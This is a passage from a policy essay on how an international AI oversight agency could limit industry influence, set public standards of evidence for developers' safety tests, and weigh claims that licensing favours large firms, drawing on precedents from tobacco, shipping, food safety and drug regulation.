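This comes to about $8 million per model and $1.1 million per technical employee, and it leaves nearly $39 million of a $200 million budget for the agency's other work. The British institute spends roughly $800,000 per technical employee, if its budget is eight times CAISI's and it has 100 technical staff. The real gap may be smaller, because the British figure may not include the full cost of the public computers the institute uses.

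The pay assumption is the one most likely to be too low. The supplement would bring the cost of a scarce specialist to $450,000 a year, less than half of what the lab in the earlier example offered an inspector. Raising the supplement to $500,000 for all 30 specialists would add $9 million before the reserve. That would be worth paying if the developers' engineers would otherwise interpret the results.

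Computing is a bigger risk to the budget because nobody knows how much computing power it will take to test future models. If its cost doubled, the total would rise to about $227 million, more than the agency's entire budget. It would then be better to test the five or six most capable models fully than to give every model a shallower test. The others could get a shorter test, followed by a full one if the results looked worrying.

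The agency also has to decide whether to rent or buy its chips. The $60 million for computing pays for 20 million chip-hours, or about 2,300 chips running all year. If each chip cost $50,000, including its share of the servers and cables, buying them would cost $115 million, or $29 million a year over four years. Electricity, buildings and engineers would add to this, but owning could still be cheaper if the machines stayed busy. But the agency would need most of the money upfront, and the chips might be out of date before they wore out.

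Renting also has a drawback, because the obvious suppliers, Amazon, Google and Microsoft, develop frontier models or own stakes in companies that do. They could raise the price, learn when a big test was about to start, or make the agency wait longest for new chips. Member states could instead offer time on their public supercomputers at a fixed price. Britain already does this for its institute, although its new biosecurity laboratory will also use up to £200 million of model credits from OpenAI and Anthropic. The agency's testers should refuse such gifts. A sensible mix would be to own enough machines for the most sensitive tests, use public supercomputers for most of the rest, and rent from cloud companies only when both are full.

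## Limiting the role of industry advisers

An agency with its own laboratory would still need to consult developers before making rules for them. Only a developer knows how often it changes a model, which records it keeps and how long a new safeguard would take to build. The agency should ask developers for this information and whether a proposed rule is feasible. It should not let them choose which problems it works on, draft its rules, vote on them or see its decisions early.

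When a developer reports that a test takes eight weeks, the agency can check that fact. If the developer then asks for a shorter test, its expertise doesn't entitle it to a decision in its favour.

| Stage of a rule | What developers may do | What they may not do |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing the topic | Report incidents and suggest topics in public | Set or veto the agenda |
| Gathering evidence | Supply data and answer questions as hearing experts | Select or summarise other people's evidence |
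| Writing the draft | Answer the drafters' factual questions on the record | Write the text, or see it before the public does |
| Consultation | Try the rule out on a model, and comment by the same deadline as everyone else | Negotiate in private |
| Decision | Read it when the public does | Vote, or speak for a member state |
| After adoption | Ask what the rule means and get a published answer | Agree on a private interpretation |

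The same limits should apply to trade associations, and to any consultants or law firms that a developer pays.

### The tobacco treaty's rule on contact

The strictest model is Article 5.3 of the WHO Framework Convention on Tobacco Control, which requires governments to protect their tobacco policies from the industry's commercial interests. WHO's *Guidelines for implementation of Article 5.3* (2008) set out the details and apply to every branch of government.

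Swasticharan's *Avoiding Unnecessary Interactions with the Tobacco Industry* summarises the rules on contact. Officials should deal with the industry only when strictly necessary, and in public whenever possible, for example at a public hearing. They should avoid anything that looks like a partnership. The Norwegian government's *Limiting interactions with the tobacco industry* advises that meetings with politicians are normally unnecessary, because they are bound to be about policy, and that any meetings with the government should stay at a technical level.

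Governments comply unevenly with limits on tobacco industry influence. The Global Center for Good Governance in Tobacco Control's *Global Tobacco Industry Interference Index 2025* (2025) found that scores had worsened in 46 of 100 countries and improved in 34. Governments lost marks for letting the industry help make policy, meeting it without disclosure or accepting its donations. Assunta and Dela Rosa's *2025 Global Tobacco Industry Interference Index* (2025) describes how companies bypassed health ministries by lobbying legislators and the ministries of finance, trade and agriculture. An AI developer could similarly bypass the agency's technical staff, so a contact rule that covered only those staff would miss much of the lobbying.

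The index is a rough measure. Civil society groups score each country on 20 questions using public information, so they cannot count secret meetings (Global Tobacco Index, 2025). Scores also partly reflect policy. New Zealand fell from 2nd place in 2023 to 53rd in 2025, and RNZ's *'Most deteriorated'* (2025) gave the repeal of its smokefree generation laws as a main reason, although a government could repeal such laws without any improper contact with the industry.

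The case for isolating tobacco companies rests on what Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids' *Essential Elements of FCTC Article 5.3* calls the "inherently deadly nature" of tobacco, which puts the industry's goals in permanent conflict with public health. AI models, by contrast, have many legitimate uses, and a developer may sincerely want the agency to find a dangerous fault. The agency also needs regular contact with developers to inspect their models, so it has to rely on disclosing meetings rather than limiting their number. If a meeting covers something that would help an attacker, the agency can still publish the date, the attendees' names and the general subject.

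### Company employees on national delegations

A developer that the agency kept off its committees could still take part in meetings if a government appointed one of the developer's employees as a delegate. This has happened at the International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN agency that regulates shipping. Offshore Energy's *TI* (2018) reported on a study by the anti-corruption group Transparency International, which found that company employees had dominated some delegations. These delegates could determine their government's position, and no conflict-of-interest rules or code of conduct applied to them.

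Outsiders had little chance of learning what individual delegates said at the International Maritime Organization (IMO). Transparency International's *Governance at the International Maritime Organisation* (2018) found that the IMO's meeting reports normally left out delegates' individual positions. Port Technology's *Transparency Report* adds that journalists could not name speakers without their consent and that the IMO had no power to investigate delegates. The study did praise the IMO for making its formal rules easy to find.

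The study also raised concerns about the influence of five states where shipowners had registered 52% of the world's commercial fleet. Frontier AI is even more concentrated, so a few delegations would matter a great deal to developers.

By November 2018, the International Maritime Organization (IMO) had created a working group on governance reform. Transparency International's *Obstacles to reform at UN shipping agency threaten climate goals* (2018) urged the IMO to let the group increase public scrutiny. In 2021, member states agreed to enlarge the IMO's Council from 40 seats to 52. This change gives more governments a say but does not limit whom they can send to represent them.

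The AI agency's founding treaty should bar anyone employed or paid by a frontier developer from speaking or voting on a state's behalf. Each delegate would name her employer when registering, and the agency would publish the employers' names along with each state's position. The ban would be hardest on small countries that have no AI specialists in government and might otherwise borrow one from a company, so the agency should pay for independent advisers for them.

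### How the EU drafted its code for general-purpose AI

The EU has already written detailed rules for frontier developers with the developers' help. Its Code of Practice, drafted between September 2024 and July 2025, sets out how developers can meet their duties under the AI Act. Signing is voluntary, but a company that signs can use the Code to show that it complies with the Act.

Thirteen independent chairs and vice-chairs, including Bengio, wrote the European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025). According to the draft, the AI Office selected them for their expertise and independence, which included having no financial interests. Nearly 1,000 participants joined the process. The drafters received 427 submissions before they began writing, 354 on their first draft and 336 on their second.

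Model providers also had separate workshops with the chairs. The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* explains that the Commission invited them because the Code was mainly for them. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Coded for Privileged Access* (2025), a joint investigation with the campaign group LobbyControl, counted 15 US companies among those invited, nearly half the total. They included Google, Microsoft, Meta, Amazon, OpenAI and Anthropic.

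Other participants had to submit questions in advance and vote for the ones they wanted the chairs to answer. MediaLaws' *The GPAI Code of Practice, a long journey not over yet* reports that each of the four working groups had about 300 members and that only ten preselected people could speak at a meeting. Over three meetings, at most about one member in ten could have spoken.

Corporate Europe Observatory's sources said that the AI Office had promised to share minutes of the provider workshops but had not done so. Civil society groups got their own workshop only after the third draft. According to one participant, officials told them at that point that only minor changes were still possible.

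*Big Tech watered down AI Code of Practice* (Kroet, 2025) quotes a Commission spokesman who denied any "structural favouring" and said that all participants had used the same channels. That is hard to reconcile with the Commission's own account of the provider workshops. A better defence is that the AI Office consulted more widely than it had to, since the AI Act lets it invite developers to help draw up a code and gives civil society only an optional supporting role. The chairs promised to make the process as transparent as possible, and *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published* (European Commission, 2025) mentions their plan for extra workshops with civil society and with companies that build on others' models. Google had complained that other participants heavily outweighed developers.

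The most serious allegation, made by Nemitz and Oueslati (2025) in *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice*, is that a few leading US companies had exclusive access to the latest text in the last few months of drafting. *Regulating General Purpose AI in the EU* (Torchio and Goodger, 2025) cites working group members who said that the Commission had become much less open around the time of the third draft. A company that sees a draft early can lobby against a clause before its supporters know that it is at risk.

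Developers could also threaten not to sign. Meta announced in February 2025, five months before the final text was published, that it would not sign. Nemitz and Oueslati argue that this threat was more powerful because some officials treated signatures as the measure of success. An agency with binding rules would be less exposed to it.

Developers could also gain influence through an agency's outside contractors. The AI Office hired the consultancies Wavestone and Intellera and the think tank CEPS to support the drafting. Wavestone helped Microsoft sell its Copilot assistant in France, Intellera belonged to Accenture, which works with several model providers, and CEPS had Google, Meta and Microsoft among its paying members. Kroet (2025), in *Conflicted consultants influencing EU's AI Code*, reported that campaigners were taking the matter to the European Ombudsman. Christoph Demmke, a professor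 of public management, told Corporate Europe Observatory that such ties are not automatically a conflict of interest. But the contractors reportedly summarised participants' comments for the drafters, a role that would let them leave things out. An international agency should therefore have its own staff write such summaries.

### What changed between the drafts

| Provision | What happened to it | What companies had wanted |
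|---|---|---|
| Large-scale illegal discrimination | On the mandatory list of risks in the second draft and the optional list in the third | Google and Microsoft asked for this move |
| Copyright checks on data from third parties | "Due diligence" in the second draft, "reasonable efforts" to get information in the third | Google and Microsoft objected to the stricter version |
| Terms of use that forbid copyright infringement | In both drafts, with an exemption for open models in the third | Technology companies opposed the copyright measures generally |
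| Outside assessment of the riskiest models | Kept in the final Code, with an exemption for models similar to ones already judged safe | Industry bodies called it burdensome |

The change on discrimination is the best evidence of industry influence. The European Commission's *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024) required signatories to treat large-scale illegal discrimination as a systemic risk, which they have to assess and reduce. Google and Microsoft then used identical words to ask for its removal from the mandatory list, according to lobby papers that Corporate Europe Observatory obtained. The third draft made it optional. (Torchio and Goodger wrongly say that the second draft had already done so.)

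This sequence does not prove that the companies caused the change. The AI Act defines a systemic risk as one specific to the abilities of the most advanced models, and a much weaker model can also discriminate. The chairs could have moved discrimination for that reason alone. In *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025), CDT argues that this reading is too narrow because the Act itself mentions discrimination as an example. The final Code dropped the two-tier list and included risks to fundamental rights among the possible systemic risks, although Torchio and Goodger wanted it to cover discrimination more clearly.

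The campaigners overstated their case on copyright. They wrote that a ban on infringing uses had become a duty to make reasonable efforts, but the second draft had only required developers to put such a ban in their terms of use. Slaughter and May's *Copyright and the third draft of the EU GPAI Code* found that the third draft kept this requirement and most of the other core measures.

Torchio and Goodger also regret that the final Code left out protection for whistleblowers, but they judge it an acceptable compromise. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) concludes that industry significantly shaped the Code and that developers have considerable discretion in how they comply. By the definition of capture used here, industry influence is likely, but harm to the public is still disputed.

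Developers have continued to have a forum for discussing the Code since its adoption. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) describes a taskforce of signatories, which the AI Office chairs. CADE's *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and copyright obligations* (2026) reports that the taskforce's fourth meeting, in July 2026, covered safety and copyright measures. Such meetings can settle what a vague rule requires in practice, so the agency should open any similar forum to observers and publish the forum's conclusions.

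### Rules for advisory committees

Governments have long had rules for committees that include outside interests. The US Federal Advisory Committee Act of 1972 requires balanced membership, public notice of meetings and detailed minutes. Meetings are normally open to the public, a government official must attend, and a committee usually expires after two years unless the government renews it. However, subcommittees that report to a main committee can generally meet in private, and the main committee may simply approve what they wrote. The agency should therefore apply its rules for advisory committees to every subgroup.

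The European Commission's rules for its expert groups distinguish members who sit in a personal capacity, and must act independently, from those who represent an interest. The agency should make the same distinction and allow a developer's employees to sit only as the developer's representatives, not as independent experts.

The European Commission's rules for expert groups do not automatically cover private organisations that do a regulator's work. The Commission asked two such organisations, CEN and CENELEC, to write technical standards for the AI Act. The Commission told Corporate Europe Observatory that it could not share the minutes of their committee widely because of data protection and copyright. It also said that the committee had an exceptionally high number of civil society experts. In September 2025, the European Ombudsman opened an inquiry and asked the Commission whether similar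 rules should apply (European Ombudsman, *How the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*).

Committee rules can also fail to cover advisers who are appointed individually. In 2026, the European Commission made Jim Hagemann Snabe, who chairs the supervisory board of Siemens, its envoy for industrial AI. Agence Europe's *European Commission says it has put “robust safeguards” in place* (2026) reported that he would suspend several other board roles, including one at Google Cloud. Campaigners still objected, and *TI EU welcomes EU Ombudsman inquiry into Commission AI envoy appointment* (Engelbrecht-Bogdanov, 2026) announced that the Ombudsman had opened an inquiry in September.

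Suppose the agency sets up a committee of 20 to comment on published drafts. Civil society and academia have six seats each, small developers and companies that use AI have three each, and frontier developers have two. If six frontier developers take turns in one-year terms, each gets a seat one year in three. Rotation keeps any one company's staff from becoming permanent advisers, and the agency loses little information because developers without a seat can still comment in writing.

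Even with equal numbers of seats, large developers can have more influence than charities, because a large developer can send a lawyer, an engineer and a policy team to support its member, while a charity may have one person following the whole process. The agency should therefore pay for members' time and staff support as well as their travel. Giving each of the nine civil society and small-developer members $60,000 a year for their time and a part-time assistant would cost $540,000, or about 0.3% of a $200 million budget.

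Publishing comments would let outsiders notice when competitors submit the same wording, as Google and Microsoft did in papers that were confidential at the time. The agency should also publish a written reply to every industry proposal it adopts, naming the company, the evidence, the main objections and the reason for agreeing. If 336 submissions contained ten proposals each and the agency adopted 5% of the proposals, it would have to write 168 replies, which would take one person about eight weeks at two hours per reply.

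### The danger of unworkable rules

Developers can fairly object that people who have never run a frontier model may write rules that nobody can follow. Nemitz and Oueslati reply that companies often call a rule impossible and then comply with it. Google said it could not handle requests to delete personal information under Europe's "right to be forgotten", but now handles hundreds of thousands a year. Some complaints are true, however, so the agency needs a way to identify them.

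Suppose a draft rule requires an eight-week test whenever a developer changes a model or its safety filters. A developer objects that it changes its filters 50 times a year, which would mean 400 weeks of testing, and proposes exempting all filter changes. The agency requests the developer's change log and confirms the number. It then publishes the objection, and a small developer with a funded seat on the committee replies that its own automated check takes two days. In a trial on three companies' models, this check catches most of the faults that the full test catches.

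The agency could then require the two-day check after each filter change and the full test only when the check finds a problem. That would take 100 days of automated checks a year, which can run while the developer's staff do other work. In its written reply, the agency would accept the developer's figure but reject the exemption, which would let a developer weaken a filter without anyone testing the result. The developer's evidence would have kept the agency from adopting an impossible rule, but the agency would have to write the text itself to keep the exemption out.

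## Setting public standards of evidence

If a developer says it changes its safety filters 50 times a year, an inspector can count the changes in a log. A claim that a model is safe is harder to check, because the developer usually designed the test, ran it, chose whether to report it and kept the raw results. The UN's scientific panel relied heavily on test results reported by developers in its first report. Even an agency with its own laboratory could repeat only some of the tests.

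A developer can mislead the agency without reporting anything false. Suppose a model really does help people with a dangerous task, but a small trial has a 20% chance of missing the effect. If the developer runs five such trials, the chance that at least one of them misses it is

1 − 0.8⁵ ≈ 67%.

The developer could then publish that trial alone, and readers would have no way of knowing about the other four.

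### What the standard has to settle

A standard of evidence should require disclosure of who designed, ran and paid for a test. It should also require registering the test plan with the agency before the test begins. The plan should name the exact version of the model, the tools it may use, the number of attempts and the result that would count as a failure. Otherwise a developer can see a bad score and then decide that it was acceptable.

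The standard must also cover whether other people can repeat the test and how much of it the public can see. A test can do well on one of these and badly on the other. For example, a developer might register a test that nobody else has the access to repeat. It is also possible for a university to publish all its data without ever having registered its plan.

### The dispute over glyphosate

EFSA had a similar problem with glyphosate, a widely used weedkiller. In March 2015, WHO's cancer research agency classified it as probably carcinogenic to humans. Eight months later, EFSA concluded that it was unlikely to cause cancer. The two bodies had approached the question differently, and EFSA had also used unpublished studies from manufacturers. Outsiders could not read those studies to judge whether they supported its conclusion.

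*European Court Annuls Prior Judgments to Protect Testing Information Related to Glyphosate* (Burchi, 2019) describes two requests for the studies. In 2014, Anthony Tweedale asked for two toxicity studies that EFSA had treated as key to the acceptable daily intake. Heidi Hautala and three other members of the European Parliament later requested parts of 12 unpublished studies on cancer. EFSA withheld material in both cases to protect the companies' commercial interests.

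On 7 March 2019, the EU's General Court annulled both refusals. FeedNavigator's *EU court overturns EFSA decision to withhold unpublished studies* (2019) reports that the court found an overriding public interest in disclosure because the studies contained information about emissions into the environment. According to the European Ombudsman's summary of both rulings, the public was entitled to know what companies released and to understand how those emissions could affect the environment.

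The reform that followed was already under way before these rulings, so they did not cause it. The Food Standards Agency (2019) traces it to a 2017 citizens' initiative to ban glyphosate, which led the Commission to promise a new law that December and propose one in April 2018. EUbusiness dates the provisional agreement on the text to 12 February 2019, three weeks before the rulings. However, the court strengthened the public's right to see pesticide studies before the new law was adopted.

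An AI agency could not rely on the court's reasoning, because a chatbot's answers are not emissions into the environment. Its founding treaty would have to require safety evidence to be public unless the developer can justify keeping it secret.

### How the food safety reform works

Under the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2019/1381* (2019), companies must still show that a product is safe before they sell it, but since March 2021 they have had to disclose much more about how they show this.

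A company must tell the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) about every study it commissions or carries out to support an application. The text in the Official Journal of the European Union (2019) requires the study's title and scope, the laboratory's name, and the starting and planned completion dates. Laboratories in the EU must also notify EFSA, so it can compare the two lists. If an application includes a study that EFSA was not told about, or omits one that it was, EFSA rejects the application unless the company has a valid excuse. The company can fix the problem and apply again, but EFSA then waits six months before checking whether the new application is valid.

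Once EFSA accepts an application as valid, it publishes the non-confidential version and asks the public whether other relevant evidence exists. Its staff can advise a company before the company applies, and EFSA publishes a summary of the advice, but the staff who gave it may not do preparatory work on the application. An AI agency should copy this separation, because an official who has helped a developer prepare its evidence may be reluctant to find fault with that evidence.

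The reform also allows publicly funded verification studies when there is serious controversy or results conflict. EFSA commissions them, but only the European Commission can request one under this provision. The AI agency should be able to start such a study itself, because if it needed permission from its member states, a developer's home government could try to block the study.

### How the reform has worked

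Companies and laboratories notified EFSA of 26,473 studies between March 2021 and November 2024, according to slides it presented to its stakeholder forum (EFSA, 2024). EFSA can now use this record to look for missing results.

The public has made less use of its new access. EFSA held 559 consultations on applications in that period and received 48 comments, or fewer than one for every ten consultations. Its 131 consultations on pesticide assessment reports drew 1,079 comments, but 757 concerned two substances, glyphosate and metam. Comments are a crude measure, since a scientist can use a published file without writing to EFSA. Still, an AI agency shouldn't assume somebody will read what it publishes. It could pay a few independent researchers to examine each developer's evidence.

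Many companies failed to comply with the notification rule. Almagro and Gosálbez, who are consultants to such companies, wrote in *Novel Foods* (2023) that EFSA had terminated more than half of all new applications for novel foods since 2021 because they broke the reform's rules. That figure seems too high. Meat-Milk, a trade website, counted 51 applications, of which EFSA had evaluated 19 and rejected 10. The rejections were 53% of the evaluated applications but only a fifth of the total.

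Even so, rejecting ten of 19 applications over paperwork suggests that the rule was unclear. Almagro and Gosálbez blame confusion over what counted as a study. Almost 60% of the terminations involved stability tests, and EFSA later confirmed that companies must notify it of these. Over 60% involved tests of a product's identity, composition or physical properties, which EFSA later exempted, and some involved both kinds of test. An AI agency should publish its definitions, with examples, before it rejects any submissions.

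Companies still complain about the cost. In its *Open industry letter on better EFSA performance* (2025), FEFANA, an association of feed ingredient makers, objected to the extra administration and the specialised staff it requires. This burden will be heavier for a small company than a large one. But when the European Commission proposed simplifying food safety law in December 2025, the title of its *Commission Staff Working Document* (2025) listed the laws to be amended, and the general food law, which contains the notification and publication rules, was not among them.

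Notification also cannot show whether a laboratory did its work properly. EFSA (2026) selected 18 studies for its 2025 programme of audits on good laboratory practice and requested three more. It finished 17 audits by the end of the year, including some from earlier programmes, and one could not confirm that the laboratory had followed the required practice. Seventeen audits are too few to estimate how common the problem is, but this case shows why the AI agency should inspect the raw records behind some registered tests.

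### What drug regulators publish

Under EU food law, EFSA publishes a notified study only if the company goes on to apply for approval, so a company that gets a bad result and abandons the product can keep the result private. EU drug law largely prevents this. The sponsor of a clinical trial must enter it in a public register before it starts and post a summary of the results, normally within a year of the trial's end, even if the drug never goes on sale.

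An AI agency should follow the drug rule. A developer that gets an alarming test result might not release the model but keep using it internally, where it could still cause harm. The agency would need to know about that result even if the developer had not submitted any application.

The European Medicines Agency also publishes the long clinical reports that companies submit with their applications. These reports can change conclusions about a drug. Independent reviewers who obtained the full reports on Tamiflu, an influenza drug that governments had stockpiled, concluded in 2014 that it shortened adults' symptoms by less than a day. They found no good evidence that it reduced hospital admissions.

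Enforcement has been weaker than the rules. By early 2018, sponsors had posted results for only about half of the EU trials whose results were due, and universities did much worse than companies. The medicines agency stopped publishing most new clinical reports in December 2018, as it prepared to move from London to Amsterdam, and did not resume until September 2023. An AI agency should give publication its own budget, because otherwise it may be the first task staff drop when they are busy.

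### Why registration is harder for AI

A drug company is unlikely to run a large trial secretly before registering it, because the trial would take years and be very expensive. An AI developer can run many tests in an afternoon, so it could privately find a version of the test that its model passes, then register that version as if it didn't know the result. There may also be no outside laboratory to file a matching notification.

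The agency can make rehearsal less useful by adding its own secret questions after the developer registers the plan. It can also require an automatic log of every test for dangerous abilities, with the developer sending the agency a cryptographic hash of the log each week. If the developer later deleted an embarrassing result, an inspector who asked for the log would find that it no longer matched the hash. The developer could still leave a test out of the log from the start, so inspectors would need to compare some logs with records of computing use.

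Developers also run thousands of routine checks while training a model, and registering each one would give the agency too much paperwork. Developers should fully register only the tests they intend to use as evidence of safety, and the log is enough for the others.

EFSA's six-month wait would be too harsh a penalty for an honest mistake, because a frontier model can lose much of its commercial value in that time. For a late registration, the agency could disregard the result and make the developer pay for a supervised retest. It should reserve long delays for developers that conceal results.

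### What AI developers must disclose in late 2026

The EU and California have the two most important sets of disclosure rules. Under the EU's AI Act, developers of the most capable general-purpose models must evaluate them and give technical documentation to the AI Office on request. The Code of Practice sets out the details for companies that sign it. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, places its main duties on frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

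| | EU Code of Practice | California's SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| What officials receive | The developer's safety framework and a full report on each model, with at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test | Reports of critical safety incidents, and summaries of risks from models in use inside the company |
| What the public receives | Summaries, but only where necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks | The safety framework, and a report on each new model that summarises its assessments of catastrophic risk |
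| What developers may withhold from the public | Details that would weaken safeguards, and sensitive commercial information | Trade secrets, and details that could harm cybersecurity, public safety or national security |

The EU's approach gives officials more to check than California's does, but California's gives the public a firmer right to a report. Other governments are adding their own rules. South Korea's AI Basic Act, also in force since January 2026, requires developers of the largest models to submit the results of their risk management to the government. New York's RAISE Act is due to take effect in January 2027.

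Neither the Code nor SB 53 requires developers to register tests in advance. SB 53 does forbid materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, which might cover a developer that published one reassuring trial and hid four worrying ones. But California's attorney general would first have to learn about the hidden trials. The maximum penalty of $1 million per violation is also small for frontier developers.

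### The quality of model reports

Developers publish model reports to describe a model's abilities, tests and safeguards. *EvalCards* (Dhar, Sánchez Villegas et al., 2025) reviews earlier research and identifies three main problems with how developers report tests: other people cannot reproduce the results, readers struggle to find or understand them, and holding anyone accountable for them is hard. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, which Stanford researchers help to compile, gave companies an average of about 40 points out of 100 in 2025, down from 58 a year earlier. The index had changed its criteria, so the fall may partly reflect harder questions.

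Better templates would help with some of this. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) cites STREAM, a standard by Tegan McCaslin, Jide Alaga and colleagues for reporting tests of chemical and biological risks. The agency could adopt a standard like this instead of inventing its own, provided developers did not control later revisions.

A complete report can still describe a bad test. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), which presents a system for summarising published AI tests, warns that developers may treat a high completeness score as proof of quality, which it calls "safetywashing". The system doesn't judge whether a result is good enough for a regulator, and it covers only the results in its records. A template can reveal that a developer forgot to state the number of attempts, but a test that the developer never mentioned would show up only in a register or a log.

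### What to keep secret

Some evidence should not be public. A detailed record of a model helping with a biological weapon could help an attacker, and published test questions could end up in the next model's training data. Developers also have real trade secrets, such as their training methods. But they could use any of these reasons to hide an embarrassing score, so the agency should not let them decide alone what stays secret.

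EFSA's procedure is a good starting point for handling trade secrets. A company can request secrecy only for certain kinds of information, such as its manufacturing process or business strategy, and must show that disclosure could cause significant harm. It submits one complete version of its application and one without the parts it wants kept secret. EFSA publishes the second version while it considers the request. Details of the manufacturing process or the product's composition can't be kept secret if they are relevant to safety.

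The procedure is slow and takes a lot of work. EFSA has ten weeks to decide on a request. The company then has two weeks to ask for reconsideration, and EFSA has three weeks to answer and must wait at least two more weeks before publishing. Those 17 weeks could cover most of the time that a frontier model is the newest on the market. EFSA made 518 such decisions in 2025, and its director has spoken of the need to overcome confidentiality problems under the reform, according to Food Safety Magazine. An AI agency that handled 20 models a year, with five requests per model, would have only 100 decisions to make, so it could aim to make each one within two weeks.

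| Choice | Where it works best | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Full publication | Scores, methods, funding and the number of tests | Can help attackers or spoil a test |
| Redaction with reasons | Trade secrets inside a report that is otherwise public | Outsiders cannot check whether the reasons are true |
| Delayed release | Software flaws awaiting repair, and questions the agency has stopped using | Useless for information that stays dangerous |
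| Confidential annex for cleared reviewers | Biological details and questions still in use | A small group of reviewers may miss errors or become too close to developers |

The agency should publish scores and methods in full by default and explain every redaction. SB 53 already requires developers to describe and justify their redactions as far as security allows, and to keep the original text for five years. If the agency delays a release, it should set a fixed publication date, so that a developer who wants a longer delay has to request an extension.

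Dangerous details belong in the annex. Its reviewers should come from several countries and meet the same conflict-of-interest rules as the agency's expert panels. If a reviewer thinks the public summary is misleading, she should be able to publish a dissent that leaves out the dangerous details. Without that right, the agency and a developer could use the annex to agree privately on an account that no outsider could challenge.

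If a company withdraws its application before EFSA makes a final decision on secrecy, EFSA's rules keep the information the company wanted to protect secret. The AI agency should not copy this exception, because a developer could use it to hide a failed test. The agency should publish its main findings even after a withdrawal, unless the findings themselves are dangerous.

### Grading a claim about pathogens

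Suppose a developer claims that its new model cannot help a novice make a pathogen. The agency has four pieces of evidence, all invented for this example:

- The developer's own quiz, in which the model scored 45% on biology questions and professional biologists scored 60%.
- A trial by a contractor that the developer paid. It asked 60 novices to complete a harmless laboratory task that requires similar skills. With the model's help, 6 of 30 succeeded, compared with 4 of 30 who had only a search engine.
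- A university study of the developer's previous model, which found no benefit to novices.
- The agency's own test of the new model without its safety filters. The model solved 62 of 100 problems that commonly stop beginners in a laboratory, while novices with a search engine solved 35.

The agency grades each piece of evidence from 0 to 2 in three categories. The source score is 0 if the developer ran the test, 1 if the developer paid the tester, and 2 if the tester has no financial tie to the developer. The registration score is 0 if there is no registered plan, 1 if the plan has no pass mark, and 2 if the plan is complete. The repeatability score is 0 if outsiders cannot repeat the test, 1 if they could but have not, and 2 if they have repeated it with similar results.

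| Evidence | Source | Registration | Repeatability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's quiz | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Contractor's trial | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| University study | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Agency's test | 2 | 2 | 2 |

The agency should not add the grades together. The contractor's trial and the university study would each get 4 points, but the university tested a different model, so its study provides little evidence about this one. The agency's test has the highest grades but measures knowledge, and a novice with good advice may still lack the manual skill to follow it.

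The contractor's trial comes closest to testing the claim, but it is too small to settle it. The success rate was 20% with the model and 13% without it, and the 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from roughly −12 to +25 percentage points. The results are therefore consistent with the model giving no help or nearly tripling a novice's chance of success.

The agency may conclude that the unfiltered model solves common laboratory problems better than novices with a search engine, and that nobody has ruled out a large benefit to novices, but not that the model enables novices to make a pathogen. If the agency puts the burden of proof on the applicant, as EU food law does, it should reject the developer's claim as unproven.

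The developer could then claim instead that its filters block the dangerous advice, but that claim would need separate tests. Or the agency could commission a larger trial, which would need about 140 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling of the success rate from 13%. At $10,000 per participant, the trial would cost $2.8 million, which the agency could pay from the nearly $39 million left after its testing budget. The agency should register the plan before recruiting anyone and publish the result even if the developer turns out to be right.

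## Whether licensing favours the largest AI firms

A $2.8 million safety trial would be a minor expense for a developer that earns $20 billion a year, but a serious one for a company that earns $50 million. Critics of AI regulation, who object mainly to licensing, argue that such costs would protect the largest firms from competition, and that this is why those firms ask for regulation.

### The argument in numbers

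Licensing could favour the largest firms because many compliance costs are the same for every firm. Suppose a licence requires documents, audits and security staff costing $10 million a year. That would be 20% of revenue for a new firm earning $50 million, but 0.05% for an established firm earning $20 billion. Some new firms would give up, and established firms would keep customers they might otherwise have lost. Established firms would therefore have a reason to ask for strict rules.

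The last step holds only if the incumbent gains more than it pays. Suppose a successful entrant would cost the incumbent $120 million a year in profit. If the licence makes that entry 10 percentage points less likely, the incumbent gains an expected $12 million and pays $10 million. If the reduction is only 5 points, the expected gain is $6 million and the incumbent loses money.

A licence can also delay a product, which costs larger firms more. In an invented example where a new model would bring the incumbent an extra $2 billion a year, a one-month delay would cost it about $167 million in revenue, far more than the paperwork. A large developer that cares only about profit could therefore support audits and reports but oppose letting the agency delay or refuse a release, so "strict rules" is too broad a term for working out what incumbents want.

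### Stigler's theory and its evidence

*The theory of economic regulation* (Stigler, 1971) argued that industries usually acquire regulation for their own benefit. A government can give firms cash, keep out new competitors, hold back substitute products or help fix prices. Stigler expected firms with political power to prefer limits on new competitors over cash, because any subsidy would attract new firms seeking a share. Voters rarely stop such policies. Limits on oil imports cost Americans at least $5 billion a year, but each voter lost too little to study the policy, while the industry gained enough to lobby for it.

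His best-known example was the Civil Aeronautics Board, which had not let any new major airline start since its creation in 1938. He also cited research that found federal control over deposit insurance had cut the rate of new bank openings by 60%.

Stigler's statistics covered trucks and occupational licences. In the early 1930s, trucks were taking business from the railways, and every state limited their size and weight. He found that states allowed heavier trucks where farmers owned more of them, where railways mostly carried goods over long distances and so competed less with trucks, and where the roads were better. Texas and Louisiana let a truck carry 14,000 pounds if it served only one railway station, but 7,000 if it served two or more and so could compete with the trains.

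The evidence on occupations was weaker. Stigler expected states to license an occupation sooner if it had more members and if more of them lived in large cities, but over half of his estimates were not statistically significant. A critique in ProMarket, published by a research centre named after Stigler, notes that he used only two brief case studies and very basic statistics. Later events also counted against his theory. The United States opened its airlines to new competitors in 1978 and made it much easier to start a trucking company in 1980, although many established firms objected.

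Stigler observed that a barrier to entry works badly if it covers only part of a market, because excluded suppliers find a way in. If companies in member states could freely use unlicensed Chinese models, a licence from an international agency would protect Western incumbents very little. If most countries joined and closed their markets to unlicensed models, it could protect them a great deal. Wide membership would therefore make the agency more effective but also give incumbents more reason to capture it.

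Stigler thought that regulation can favour small firms. Under the oil import limits, the smallest refiners received quotas equal to 11.4% of their daily oil use and the largest only 3.8%, because small firms have more influence in politics than in the market. Small AI companies may have similar influence, especially in countries without a frontier developer.

### Who has accused AI firms, and why

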